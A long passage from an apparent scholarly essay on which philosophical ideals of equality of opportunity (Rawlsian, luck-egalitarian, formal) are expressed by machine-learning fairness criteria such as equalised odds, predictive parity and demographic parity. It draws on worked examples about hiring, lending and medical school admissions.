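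*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses four job applicants to show that Roemer's ideal also differs from Rawls's in what it compares. Alice and Bob have five years of education each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If years of education are the measure of effort, a Rawlsian rule gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's rule gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex, and it may place Bob below Alice. This disagreement depends on treating years of education as an accurate measure of effort. If women have fewer years only because they face obstacles, Alice's five years may reflect as much ambition as Ben's seven, and a Rawlsian who cares about ambition would agree with Roemer.

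David Jenkins rejects comparing the efforts of people in radically unequal circumstances. He argues that Roemer's model wrongly treats this comparison as unproblematic and relies on types to control for those circumstances. In Roemer's later example, Jack comes from an advantaged type and Jill from a disadvantaged one, and both are at the 60th percentile of income in their type. Roemer says they have made equal efforts even though Jack may have studied for many more hours, but he adds that this is sensible only with a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

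Relying on types also creates a practical problem. Suppose a company ranks all applicants from poor families together, but half of them also had to care for a sick parent. Those applicants will tend to fill the lower ranks, and the company will mistake their lost hours for a lack of talent or ambition. Roemer accepts that unmeasured circumstances will wrongly count as effort, and replies that social science aims to get things approximately right. Recording more circumstances would help, but it takes a great deal of data. Dividing people by four levels of family income, four levels of IQ, and two categories each for sex, race and urban or rural childhood already makes 128 types. A population of about a million would have some 8,000 people per type on average, enough for a reliable ranking, but a pool of 1,000 job applicants would have fewer than eight.

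## Philosophical arguments over which technical criterion expresses which ideal

Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out which ideal each technical criterion expresses. They mostly agree that withholding the protected attribute from an algorithm achieves formal equality of opportunity at best. They disagree about equalised odds, which some regard as a version of Rawls's ideal and others as a corrected version of formal equality of opportunity.

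### Equalised odds and the label

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari and colleagues divide a person's features into those the person can fairly be held accountable for, such as job-related experience, and arbitrary ones, such as race. They leave society to decide which features are which. Let *J* be what a person ought to receive given the features they are accountable for, and *V* what they actually get. The person's advantage is *V* − *J*, which is positive if the algorithm treats them better than they deserve. On this account, an algorithm achieves Rawlsian equality of opportunity if people with the same *J* have the same prospects of advantage regardless of group.

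Equalised odds follows if the decision is itself the benefit (*V* = *Ŷ*) and the recorded label shows what people deserve (*J* = *Y*). The advantage is then *Ŷ* − 1 for people with the label 1 and *Ŷ* for people with the label 0. Since advantage differs from *Ŷ* by the same amount for everyone with the same label, equal prospects of advantage within that label amount to equal chances of acceptance, as equalised odds requires. Demographic parity follows in the same way if everybody deserves the same (*J* is constant).

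Heidari and colleagues also derive a criterion that requires the algorithm to be equally accurate for every group. To do this, they have to treat any error as a benefit to the person concerned. They see this as the criterion's basic flaw, because it does not distinguish an employee who earns more than they deserve from one who earns less. Their illustration of demographic parity is less successful. They imagine an invasive medical examination that helps people who have a disease and harms people who do not, and suppose that all patients equally deserve the right treatment. But then the benefit is a correct decision, not an examination, so their own definition leads to equal accuracy instead of demographic parity.

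Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this misreads Rawls. They distinguish fair contests at a single decision from fair life chances over a lifetime. Rawls's principle is about life chances, so they deny that demographic parity, equalised odds or equal accuracy expresses it. They classify calibration and predictive parity as formal, because both treat people with the same score alike. They call equalised odds "formal-plus", the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's term for a contest that corrects the errors of its own tests. If a test underestimates how well members of some group will later perform, a formal-plus contest gives them bonus points.

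The bonus points are still meant to find the people who will perform best. Fishkin says that in the warrior society, the warriors' children are the most likely to become the best warriors, so even a flawless test would choose them.

Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate how the contests differ with a college that admits students on a single test score. One group scores much lower than the other because of its circumstances. A formal contest applies one cut-off to everyone, which excludes the entire lower-scoring group. A formal-plus contest lowers the cut-off for the group whose future performance the test underestimates. A luck-egalitarian college ranks applicants within their own group, as Roemer proposed. If a Rawlsian college finds that Alice, who is from the disadvantaged group, is as talented as Bob, it admits both and offers Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because her circumstances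 will continue to hold her back after she arrives.

The same three authors had classified the criteria differently a year earlier. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) listed demographic parity and equalised odds as ways of implementing Rawls's ideal, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally distributed. The table compares the three classifications.

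| Criterion | Heidari and colleagues | Arif Khan and colleagues, 2021 | Arif Khan and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected attribute | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Demographic parity | Rawlsian, if everyone deserves the same | Rawlsian, if talent and motivation are equally distributed | Not Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | Rawlsian, if the label shows what people deserve | Rawlsian, if talent and motivation are equally distributed | Formal-plus |
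| Equal accuracy | Rawlsian, if every error is a benefit | Formal | Not Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | Luck-egalitarian, if the prediction shows what people deserve | Not classified | Formal |

Much of this disagreement is about what the label records. As the example of two groups of 1,000 applicants showed, an algorithm that perfectly predicts present qualification satisfies equalised odds but not Rawls's condition. Arif Khan and colleagues are therefore right about ordinary labels, such as loan repayments, sales figures and exam marks, which all depend on developed ability.

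If the label were a true record of talent and ambition, equal chances for people with the same label would be exactly Rawls's condition, applied to a single decision. Heidari and colleagues are right about this, and they make the result conditional on background not affecting *J*. They also warn that a label may reflect only the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have tainted. Applied strictly, their condition rules out nearly every label that a company or a bank has.

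The formal-plus reading also depends on an accurate label, because correcting a test's errors requires knowing who would have done well. If supervisors underrate staff from poor families, an algorithm can have equal error rates measured against the supervisors' ratings but still repeat their mistake, and so fail even the formal ideal.

### Fair equality of chances

Michele Loi and Hoda Heidari, who had both worked on the 2018 framework, later stopped tying each criterion to a particular ideal. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, let *J* stand for whatever justifies unequal outcomes in the case at hand, which could be need, effort or contribution. *V* is again the benefit a person receives, and *A* the person's group. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires that

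$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid J=j, A=a] = \mathbb{E}[V \mid J=j, A=b]$$

for every level *j* and every pair of groups. In words, people who are equally deserving in the relevant sense should be able to expect the same benefit on average, whichever group they belong to.

The principle applies only to groups that are socially salient, meaning that membership affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. If a court acquits innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, the outcomes are unjust, but the procedure may still be fair. If it acquits innocent white people more often than innocent Black people, the procedure is unfair, even if race does not cause the difference. Loi and colleagues offer the principle as a necessary but not sufficient condition of fairness, and a lottery always satisfies it.

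The principle becomes equalised odds when the decision is the benefit and the label justifies receiving it. Loi and colleagues imagine a city that pays cash to keep children in school. If the payments should go to all and only those children who would otherwise leave early, then children who would leave should have the same chance of a payment whatever their race, and so should children who would stay. This would be hard to check in practice, since the payments are meant to change who leaves. If Black children are more likely to leave school early, the white children who receive money will have needed it less, on average, than the Black children who receive it, which Loi and colleagues admit looks odd.

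Predictive parity requires the opposite roles, with the decision as the justifier and the label as the benefit. Natural cases are harder to find. Loi and colleagues describe a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to those who seem unlikely to have a fatal crash. They assume, somewhat artificially by their own account, that people who race on the company's advice deserve to survive and that people who race despite a warning deserve it less. On that assumption, drivers who receive the same advice should have the same chance of survival in every group. Insurance may be a better example. If a higher premium entitles people to more from their insurer, those who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims.

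Heidari and colleagues had relied on the same reversal in their 2018 framework when they classified predictive parity as luck-egalitarian. They compared predictive parity to drink-driving law, which punishes equally dangerous drivers alike whether or not they crash, because crashing is mostly luck. They also imagined an online course that uses students' study habits to predict whether they will pass a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so passing is the benefit, and students are responsible for the prediction because it reflects how they studied. Students with the same prediction should therefore be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

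Both examples are plausible, but they do not connect predictive parity with Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism, as the framework intends them to. Roemer compares people at the same percentile of their own group, while the proof compares people with the same prediction. Suppose the course predicts a pass for half the students in one group and a quarter of those in another, and 80% of pass predictions and 80% of fail predictions are correct in both groups. Predictive parity then holds. Roemer would say that students at the 60th percentile of each group have tried equally hard. But the student in the first group is predicted to pass, and 80% of students with that prediction do, while the student in the second group is predicted to fail, and only 20% of students with that prediction pass.

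Fair equality of chances avoids this problem by leaving *J* open. If *J* is talent and ambition and *V* is a place, the principle becomes the condition for fair equality of opportunity in a single decision. If *J* is present qualification, it requires that equally qualified people have equal chances, which is one part of the formal ideal. The principle can express either requirement but gives no basis for choosing between them. Loi and colleagues also concede that the conditions under which it reduces to one of the standard criteria may rarely hold. A suitable label may never be available, either because the records are biased or because nothing in the data corresponds to what matters morally.

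### Equal predictive values as the whole of procedural fairness

Loi and colleagues adapt an example from Robert Long to show that grades can satisfy one fairness criterion while falling far short of another. A teacher marks 606 papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students, and gives each an A or a B. Three of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims get an A. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are deserved, so predictive parity holds. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote an A paper get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who wrote one.

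If the quality of a paper justifies its grade, this teacher violates fair equality of chances. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends a view on which the teacher does not discriminate. He separates procedural fairness, which concerns how a procedure treats individuals, from distributive justice, which concerns outcomes. He argues that a computational procedure treats people equally if its predictive values are the same in every group, and that equal error rates are not a separate requirement. He now thinks he was mistaken to defend a measure based on error rates in 2023.

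Hinsch argues that the false positive rate describes people who lack the trait in question, but a bank or an airport that knew who they were would not need a prediction. He appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that an estimate should use all the available evidence. That evidence includes the algorithm's flag, and the chance that a flagged person has the trait is the predictive value. In his example, an air passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff do not know what he knows. Hinsch sees no general duty to treat people according to what only they can know about themselves.

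He adds that unequal error rates need not come from an unfair procedure, because an imperfect model with equal predictive values cannot avoid them when base rates differ between groups. Treating both criteria as equally valid would also allow "fairness shopping", in which developers could satisfy regulators with whichever criterion was cheaper to meet.

The argument from evidence shows which figure a bank needs when deciding on an applicant, but it is less clear that this settles whether the procedure is fair. Someone can reread the papers after the exam and check how the good ones were graded, and a Buddhist student who wrote an A paper seems to have a complaint even if nobody knew its true quality at the time. Hinsch could reply that a teacher who is wrong a third of the time fails another of his requirements, that the risk of error be reasonable in absolute terms. But accuracy alone does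 not remove the difficulty. If 99% of the As and 99% of the Bs were deserved in both groups, and the teacher still gave out the same numbers of each grade, about half of the Buddhists' A papers would get a B, compared with almost none of the Muslims'. Hinsch would attribute this gap to the very different shares of good papers in the two groups. He disagrees with Loi and colleagues about whether that is a good enough answer to the students concerned.

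Hinsch thinks justice requires more than a fair procedure. He adds two demands, which he classes as distributive. First, the burdens on individuals must be proportionate. A low credit rating, for example, can do far more damage to someone with little income or education than to a well-paid professional. Second, the overall distribution of benefits and burdens must be just, and Hinsch is concerned about the small share of women in senior management even where hiring is unbiased. He rejects "group fairness" because it would imply that a group can be treated unfairly when none of its members has been. But he thinks people have a claim to a fair opportunity for their groups to advance their interests, which suggests proportional representation among those who hold power.

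The procedural half of Hinsch's view resembles formal equality, except that he allows an employer to use gender as a predictor if it is statistically informative, which many formal views forbid. The distributive half is about burdens and representation. It does not include the principle that people of equal talent and ambition should have equal prospects, although one could add this to the idea of a just overall distribution.

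### Moral readings of the impossibility theorems

Hinsch argues that the impossibility theorems pose no dilemma about fair procedure, because only one of the conflicting criteria is binding. Heidari and colleagues also think the conflict is less troubling than it looks, because there is seldom a moral reason to want both equalised odds and predictive parity. Equalised odds assumes that people with the same label are equally deserving, while predictive parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given context.

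Arif Khan and colleagues first saw the theorems as a conflict between formal and substantive equality, but in the 2022 paper they read them as a conflict between two kinds of fair contest. They associate the first, which rewards past achievement, with calibration and predictive parity, and the second, which is based on estimates of future performance, with equalised odds. The two diverge when people have not had fair life chances, because morally irrelevant circumstances then affect both past achievement and predictions of future performance.

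The contrast between past and future is hard to find in the mathematics. Calibration and equalised odds both compare the same score with the same label, so if the label is success at college, both are equally about the future. Arif Khan and colleagues seem to draw the contrast by treating the score as a person's merit and the label as the reward they receive. Usually, however, the label is what a person goes on to do, and the decision is the reward.

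Their point about life chances is stronger. If groups with equal opportunities had equal base rates, the theorems would no longer force a choice. But base rates, which Arif Khan and colleagues treat as a rough proxy for life chances, don't reliably measure them. The rates could differ despite equal life chances because members of one group are less interested in a career. They could also be equal despite unequal life chances, because the more talented applicants of one group went to worse schools.

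### Cases in which a criterion and its ideal come apart

If a criterion expressed an ideal, no case should satisfy one and violate the other. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan describe a series of cases that do. They conclude that none of the three criteria they examine can serve as an off-the-shelf measure of any of the ideals they consider.

Suppose a graduate programme requires an exam held only on a minority's religious holiday. The admissions system has no data on anyone's religion, and the exam is perfectly accurate for the few members of the minority who sit it. The programme therefore meets two criteria, leaving out the protected attribute and equalised odds, but it still violates formal equality because most of the minority cannot apply. Both criteria apply only to decisions about applicants, so neither can detect a barrier that keeps people from applying.

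Formal equality can also hold when a criterion is not met. In another case, members of a minority are as qualified as the other applicants but score too low on an employer's aptitude test because of stereotype threat, the pressure people feel when they might confirm a stereotype about their group. The employer adjusts their scores to correct for this. The adjustment uses the protected attribute, but it helps the most qualified people get the job.

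Castro and colleagues argue that formal equality does not require equalised odds, but their example needs a further assumption. They imagine an accurate but imperfect test and a minority whose applicants are more often qualified, because other employers discriminate and leave good people without work. True positives are then more common in the minority, which they count as a violation of equalised odds. But the criterion concerns the share of *qualified* people who pass. If the test passes 90% of the qualified people in each group, that share is equal even though one group has more qualified people. The example does work if other employers have also left the very best minority candidates without jobs. An imperfect test is less likely to fail an outstanding person than someone who is barely good enough, so the qualified members of the minority will pass more often, although the employer has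 judged everybody by the same test.

Counterfactual fairness is no better a measure of substantive equality. Suppose a law school admits only applicants who have passed a pre-law course. The students were randomly assigned, regardless of race, to two high schools, one with excellent pre-law courses and the other with none. Race makes no difference to the decision, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but half of the students never had a chance to qualify. Now suppose students are selected by a Spanish exam for an internship that requires fluency. All of them could have taken Spanish classes, but only some did. Many Hispanic students are fluent because they speak Spanish at home. Using the exam violates counterfactual fairness, since some of these students would not have been fluent had they belonged to another group. Castro and colleagues think it is still consistent with substantive equality.

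These two verdicts depend on the substantive ideal used. Castro and colleagues use a version that requires *sufficient* opportunity for everyone to become qualified, while Rawls's condition requires *equal* prospects for people with equal talent and ambition. A Rawlsian who counts home language as part of a person's background should object to the exam, because a student who grew up with Spanish has a head start over an equally talented and ambitious classmate who did not. By contrast, Rawls's condition holds in the law school case if "background" means only the social class of one's parents and schools are assigned at random, since class then makes no difference to anyone's prospects. It fails only if one's school also counts as background.

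Castro and colleagues also test counterfactual fairness against luck egalitarianism. In one example, a bank decides whose loans to insure using very accurate predictions of each client's business decisions. Frank has a history of foolish decisions but is not about to make another, so he gets the insurance. Rita has always been responsible but is about to make one uncharacteristic mistake, so she is refused. The bank's decisions can be counterfactually fair, but luck egalitarians would object to them. In another example, a hospital divides two doses of a scarce drug to produce the greatest total benefit, which happens to mean one dose each for Alice and Bob. Luck egalitarians would not object, because the two end up equally healthy. Yet the division is counterfactually unfair if the algorithm would have divided the doses differently had Alice or Bob belonged to another group.

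Formal equality is also not always the right standard. Castro and colleagues imagine an employer who knows that poor education has left few minority applicants qualified. The employer identifies everyone who is qualified or able to learn on the job and chooses among them by lottery. The best-qualified applicants may lose the lottery, but Castro and colleagues consider the procedure fair.

### When acceptance rates should be equal

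Demographic parity appeals to people who believe that all groups are born with equal potential. American employers already follow a loose version of it, the "four-fifths rule", under which a company may face a discrimination claim if it hires members of one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. Hertweck and colleagues ask when demographic parity is morally required. They draw a first rule from Friedler and colleagues' work on worldviews, that demographic parity should be enforced exactly when groups have equal ability but biased measurement makes them look unequal.

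The rule is mathematical, so Hertweck and colleagues look for a moral reason behind it. They suggest that people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for, and nobody is responsible for how others mismeasure them. But people are not responsible for many of the conditions that shape their abilities either. In an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, a bank's records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more time to pay. Or they may be accurate but reflect life's bias, because more women are single parents and find it harder to repay. If it is unfair to penalise women for the lenders' leniency towards men, it seems equally unfair to penalise them for the social arrangements that leave them with less money.

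This extension would go too far if it covered every influence on ability. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust when they read bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures than others. Hertweck and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to unjust influences. The final rule requires demographic parity exactly when the groups have equal innate potential but differ because of biased measurement or *unjust* life's bias. They consider this the most plausible general rule, but give two counterexamples to it.

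In the first counterexample, breathing polluted air during pregnancy raises the risk that a child will have a severe congenital disorder, which is otherwise equally likely in all groups. Discrimination has forced many mothers from one group, the "greens", to live near chemical factories, so a larger share of green children develop the disorder. A therapy before birth prevents it but causes monthly migraines. An algorithm that predicts perfectly which children need the therapy will select a larger share of green children. This violates demographic parity, and the difference is due to an injustice. Yet nobody has reason to want a different decision, because every child who needs the therapy gets it and every other child avoids the migraines. Equalising the rates would harm at least one child and help none.

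Hertweck and colleagues anticipate the objection that most contests are not like this, because most people want what the algorithm allocates. They reply that a university place can harm an unprepared student, and that parole can harm someone who reoffends. Both points are true, but when places are scarce, an applicant who is less qualified because of a bad school often still has reason to prefer a different distribution. The counterexample therefore refutes the rule as a universal principle, but is much less damaging to it as a guide to competitive jobs and university places.

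The second counterexample is meant to show that demographic parity can be required even without injustice or biased measurement. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones where they are likely to save the most people, which is usually the densely populated city. One group lives mostly in the city and another mostly in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. City dwellers are perhaps ten times as likely to be saved. Hertweck and colleagues think that everyone equally deserves rescue, so both groups should have the same chance of it. They admit that this example is less robust, and that the best policy would probably be a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. The example also bears less directly on equality of opportunity, since nobody has to qualify for rescue.

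### Choosing a criterion by its effects

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the causes of group differences cannot settle the matter alone, and that one should also look at how decisions distribute benefits and harms. Heidari and colleagues had tried something similar. Following Roemer, they proposed measuring an algorithm's fairness by the average welfare of the group that fares worst under it. They trained a linear regression to predict violent crime rates from records of 1,994 American communities, and compared two methods. Theirs maximised the welfare of the worse-off group while keeping the prediction error below a set limit. The other, an existing method, tends to equalise over- and underestimates between groups. As the permitted error grew, the existing method quickly removed the differences in errors but did very badly on the welfare of the worse-off group, while theirs increased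 both the differences and the welfare.

Everything here depends on the formulas for welfare, which the authors say they made up for illustration. Let *y* be a community's actual safety on a scale from 0 to 1 and *ŷ* its predicted safety. The formulas simplify to

$$1 - 0.5\,\hat y\,(1-y) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + 2\hat y + 3\hat y y - y$$

for majority-white communities and for the others respectively. A more optimistic prediction never helps a majority-white community, and always helps the others. With accurate predictions and a safety of 0.8, the majority-white community has a welfare of 0.92 and the other has 3.72. So although Heidari and colleagues warn of "devastating" consequences for disadvantaged groups, the worse-off group in their formulas is normally the white one. The experiment does confirm that equalising errors and helping the worst-off can be different goals, but this follows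 almost directly from the formulas.

Buijsman's *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) cites a more realistic case, from work on lending by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, in which demographic parity harms the group it is supposed to help. To equalise approval rates, a bank makes more loans that members of the poorer group cannot afford, and their defaults leave them worse off. Buijsman proposes prioritising the criterion that most affects the most vulnerable group. He bases this on Rawls, but it is closer to the difference principle, which allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off, than to fair equality of opportunity. Rawls gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. A bank could follow Buijsman's advice, leave its poorest customers better off, and still give equally talented and ambitious people very different chances of a loan.

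## Philosophical arguments over whether a single decision can or should equalise life chances

The technical criteria apply to one decision at a time, but a person's prospects depend on a long series of decisions and on what happens between them. Several writers therefore conclude that no rule for a single decision can deliver substantive equality of opportunity. A useful way to test their arguments is to compare a hospital hiring a surgeon, who will start operating next week, with a medical school admitting a student, who has years to learn.

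### Before and after the contest

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of Joseph Fishkin, the legal scholar whose idea of a "formal-plus" contest Arif Khan and colleagues borrowed. Fishkin observed that equalising opportunities conflicts with rewarding performance if "success breeds success". A child who does well at school gets into a better school, learns more there and becomes a stronger candidate for university, so an early lead can grow even if every contest is fair. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody can fully equalise conditions at the "starting gate", in childhood, before letting merit decide the rest, if only because some parents are kinder and more supportive than others.

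An invented example shows how the stages combine. Take 100 people from well-off families and 100 from poor families, all equally talented and ambitious, who want to become surgeons. Because their schools differ, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second get the marks they need to apply to medical school. The medical school has 50 places and admits half the applicants from each group, 30 and 20. Of these, 90% of the well-off students complete their training, compared with 60% of the poor students, who arrive less well prepared and have to earn money on the side. This produces 27 surgeons from well-off families and 12 from poor ones. With *T* for talent and ambition and *A* for background, a person's chance of becoming a surgeon is

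$$P(\text{apply} \mid T, A) \times P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{apply}, T, A) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{admitted}, T, A).$$

The medical school equalised the second factor. The overall chances are still 27% and 12%.

Unfair decisions can also leave life chances equal. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality of opportunity describes an imaginary society of two hostile groups, equal in size and wealth, whose members favour their own group at every opportunity. Every hiring decision violates formal equality, but the effects may cancel out, leaving people of equal talent and ambition with equal prospects. Auditing hiring decisions one by one would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal the inequality in the surgeons example.

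### Green's three steps

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it is limited to a decision's inputs and outputs. He thinks this narrow focus is why the impossibility theorems seem so troubling. Some researchers respond to the theorems by choosing calibration or predictive parity and accepting unequal error rates, while others try to balance the criteria against each other. Both groups treat a perfectly accurate algorithm, which would satisfy all of these criteria at once, as the ideal.

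Green considers an algorithm that predicts crime perfectly in American courts, where judges use risk scores to decide whom to jail before trial. He argues that past and present discrimination has left many Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, and that biased arrest records explain only part of the racial difference in recorded crime. Judges who followed a perfect algorithm would therefore jail a larger share of Black defendants, which would in effect punish Black communities for conditions others imposed on them. Perfectly predicting who is qualified for a job would similarly turn unequal schooling into unequal hiring.

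Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps. The first is to ask whether the gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, he accepts the usual methods. Otherwise, the second step is to look for reforms on either side of the decision. A "relational" reform narrows the gap before people reach the decision, and a "structural" reform reduces what they lose if it goes against them. In the courts, better access to education, welfare and housing would be relational, while jailing fewer people before trial would be structural. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. The third step is to ask whether an algorithm could help with these reforms. Often it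 could not, but several states use algorithms to speed up the clearing of old criminal records.

Green also applies the method to college admissions. The relational reform is to share educational resources more equally and broaden the definition of academic performance. The structural reform is to create more ways of living well without a degree. The relational reform would clearly help poor applicants to medical school, but only future ones. The structural reform would make rejection less harmful but would not enable anyone to become a doctor.

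The method is less useful to the hospital, because the candidates have finished their schooling and neither kind of reform helps decide whom to hire this week. Green concedes that his method provides no precise roadmap, that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and that many of the reforms may be out of reach for now. The theorems also still hold, despite the "escape" in his title. Relational reforms can remove the conflict by making base rates equal, while structural reforms leave it in place but make it matter less.

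Green's goal also differs from Rawls's. Green uses "substantive equality" to mean the end of social hierarchies in which some groups count as inferior to others. A society might achieve this and still fall short of Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, because richer parents could give their children somewhat better prospects.

### More routes to success

Jain and colleagues would change the structure of opportunities. In Fishkin's terms, a "bottleneck" is a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many of the things they value. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it controls access to them. Its legitimacy depends on whether there is a good reason for it. Following Fishkin, Jain and colleagues give priority to severity, so that a severe but legitimate bottleneck deserves more scrutiny than a mild but illegitimate one. They imagine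 that Williams's warrior society sends every child to a military academy from birth. The contest would then be much fairer, but a child with a gift for scholarship or craft would still have no way to succeed.

An algorithm can make a bottleneck more severe when many organisations use it. Jain and colleagues cite a figure that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same CV-screening service. A person whom the software misjudges may then be rejected by every company that uses it. If one employer rejects applicants with gaps in their employment history, the harm is limited, but if every employer does so, people who stopped work to care for a child may find no job. Jain and colleagues want regulators to look for such patterns across a sector, since no single company can see its competitors' rejections.

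Jain and colleagues call their remedy "algorithmic pluralism". Its aim is for people with different characteristics to have various chances at the things they value, and they argue that using many algorithms or decision-makers is only a means to that end. They illustrate this with a rich society in which a single algorithm makes every decision, giving good lives to 99% of the population and excluding a different 1% each year, so nobody is shut out for long. For the same reason, they support some randomness in selection where predictions are uncertain.

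More routes can help a disadvantaged person a great deal without making chances equal. Suppose ten employers screen CVs, and at each one a talented applicant from a well-off family has a 20% chance of an interview, while an equally talented applicant from a poor family has a 10% chance. If all ten use the same program and it always gives the same answer, the chances of getting at least one interview remain 20% and 10%. If the ten employers judge independently, the chances rise to 89% and 65%. The poor applicant is much better off, but the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 24. With 30 independent employers, the chances would be 99.9% and 96%, so the gap almost disappears if there are enough routes.

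Real employers are rarely so independent, and wealthy families can adapt. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers redesigning jobs so that the best ones depend on traits spread more evenly across classes. It warns that families determined to give their children an advantage will spend their money on the new qualifications. They could do the same with each new route.

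The hospital should keep its bottleneck strict, because no one who cannot operate safely should become a surgeon there by any route. Pluralism has more to contribute earlier, when people apply to medical school. Schools could use different entrance tests from one another, so that one flawed test does not rule out a medical career, or they could admit people who have first worked as nurses. Both changes would add ways to qualify without lowering the standard for operating on patients.

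### Whether algorithms are the right thing to judge

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook on fairness and machine learning, has become sceptical of much of the field. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He thinks fairness has little to do with justice if it means a statistical property of an algorithm. If it means a property of the whole system, including the organisation, its staff and the wider society, nobody can assess it by studying the algorithm alone.

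His clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, where the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the introduction of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, releases increased by similar amounts for both groups. Comparing the scores' error rates would not have predicted the statewide difference.

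Narayanan also describes hiring software that rates applicants from video interviews or simple games. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none of them has let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video tool found that it gave the same interview a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Employers use such tools mainly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire psychologists or software engineers. So even if the tools rejected every group at the same rate, the indignity of performing for a machine would fall mostly on people with low incomes. Criteria applied to one system at a time cannot detect this. Narayanan calls fairness here "a bandage for a bandage" because he suspects that employers use the software to avoid admitting that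 they don't know how to choose good workers.

These examples support a more modest conclusion than his title suggests. They show that good statistics are not enough, but they do not show that statistics are irrelevant. Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates can be a useful warning sign, and he lists a few cases in which public scrutiny led an organisation to fix or scrap a discriminatory algorithm. He also admits that it is hard to test whether work on algorithmic fairness delays deeper reform. Where an algorithm rejects applicants without any human review, its errors are closely connected to what happens to them.

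He would like researchers to study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies" and compare very different ways of improving them. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by spending money on helping more people than on predicting more accurately who needs help most. A medical school could similarly compare a better entrance test with extra places, and might find that tutoring does more for poor students than either. The Kentucky case shows that the hospital should check how hiring panels use a score, because two panels can use the same score very differently.

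### Decisions that create qualifications

So far the critics have treated people as already qualified or unqualified when they are selected. This describes the hospital well, but a medical school gives the people it selects years of training, so its decision helps determine who becomes qualified.

The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a university choosing students for a mathematics degree, where the best-qualified applicants are those who will be best at mathematics by the end of the course. If wealthy schools raise their pupils' grades without making them better mathematicians, a more accurate entrance test would serve both merit and equal chances. But if those schools teach more mathematics, and the advantage lasts until the end of the course, the two conflict. The university could use a quota to give poorer applicants a fairer chance, but would then reject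 some applicants who are better qualified.

An applicant who knows less now but would catch up falls between these cases. They may be among the best qualified by the end-of-course standard but rank low on present marks. Longer training and better teaching may increase the number of such applicants. The hospital cannot wait for them to catch up, but a medical school can admit them without departing from merit, provided it can identify them.

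In the surgeons example, the medical school could make up for the other stages through admissions alone. If it admitted 20 well-off and 30 poor applicants, 18 from each group would complete their training, so each group would have an 18% chance overall. But 12 of the 30 poor students would drop out, and the total number of surgeons would fall from 39 to 36. If the school gave the poor students enough tutoring and money to raise their completion rate to 90%, it could admit 25 from each group and expect 45 surgeons, on average 22.5 from each. This better result requires changing what happens after selection as well as the selection itself.

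The claim that no single decision can equalise life chances is too strong, because even the hospital could do so in some cases. If it had 20 posts, it could hire 10 of the 27 qualified surgeons from well-off families and 10 of the 12 from poor ones, which would give every talented and ambitious person in both groups a 10% chance of a post. However, the hospital would have to know that the two groups were equally talented and ambitious at the start, and it would have to prefer some candidates over equally qualified ones because of their background. With 30 posts, it would run out of qualified surgeons from poor families and could equalise chances only by leaving posts empty or hiring someone unqualified.

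### Why qualifications should count at all

Patients have an obvious interest in who operates on them, but it is less obvious why a better surgeon who loses the job to the director's nephew should have a complaint of her own. T. M. Scanlon offers an explanation in *Equality of Opportunity: A Normative Anatomy*, based on a 2013 Oxford lecture. If someone objects that surgeons are better off than he is, a satisfactory answer must, according to Scanlon, establish three things: that there is good reason to have an institution that creates this inequality, that the process of filling the positions was fair, and that no wrong was involved in his lacking the qualifications to do better.

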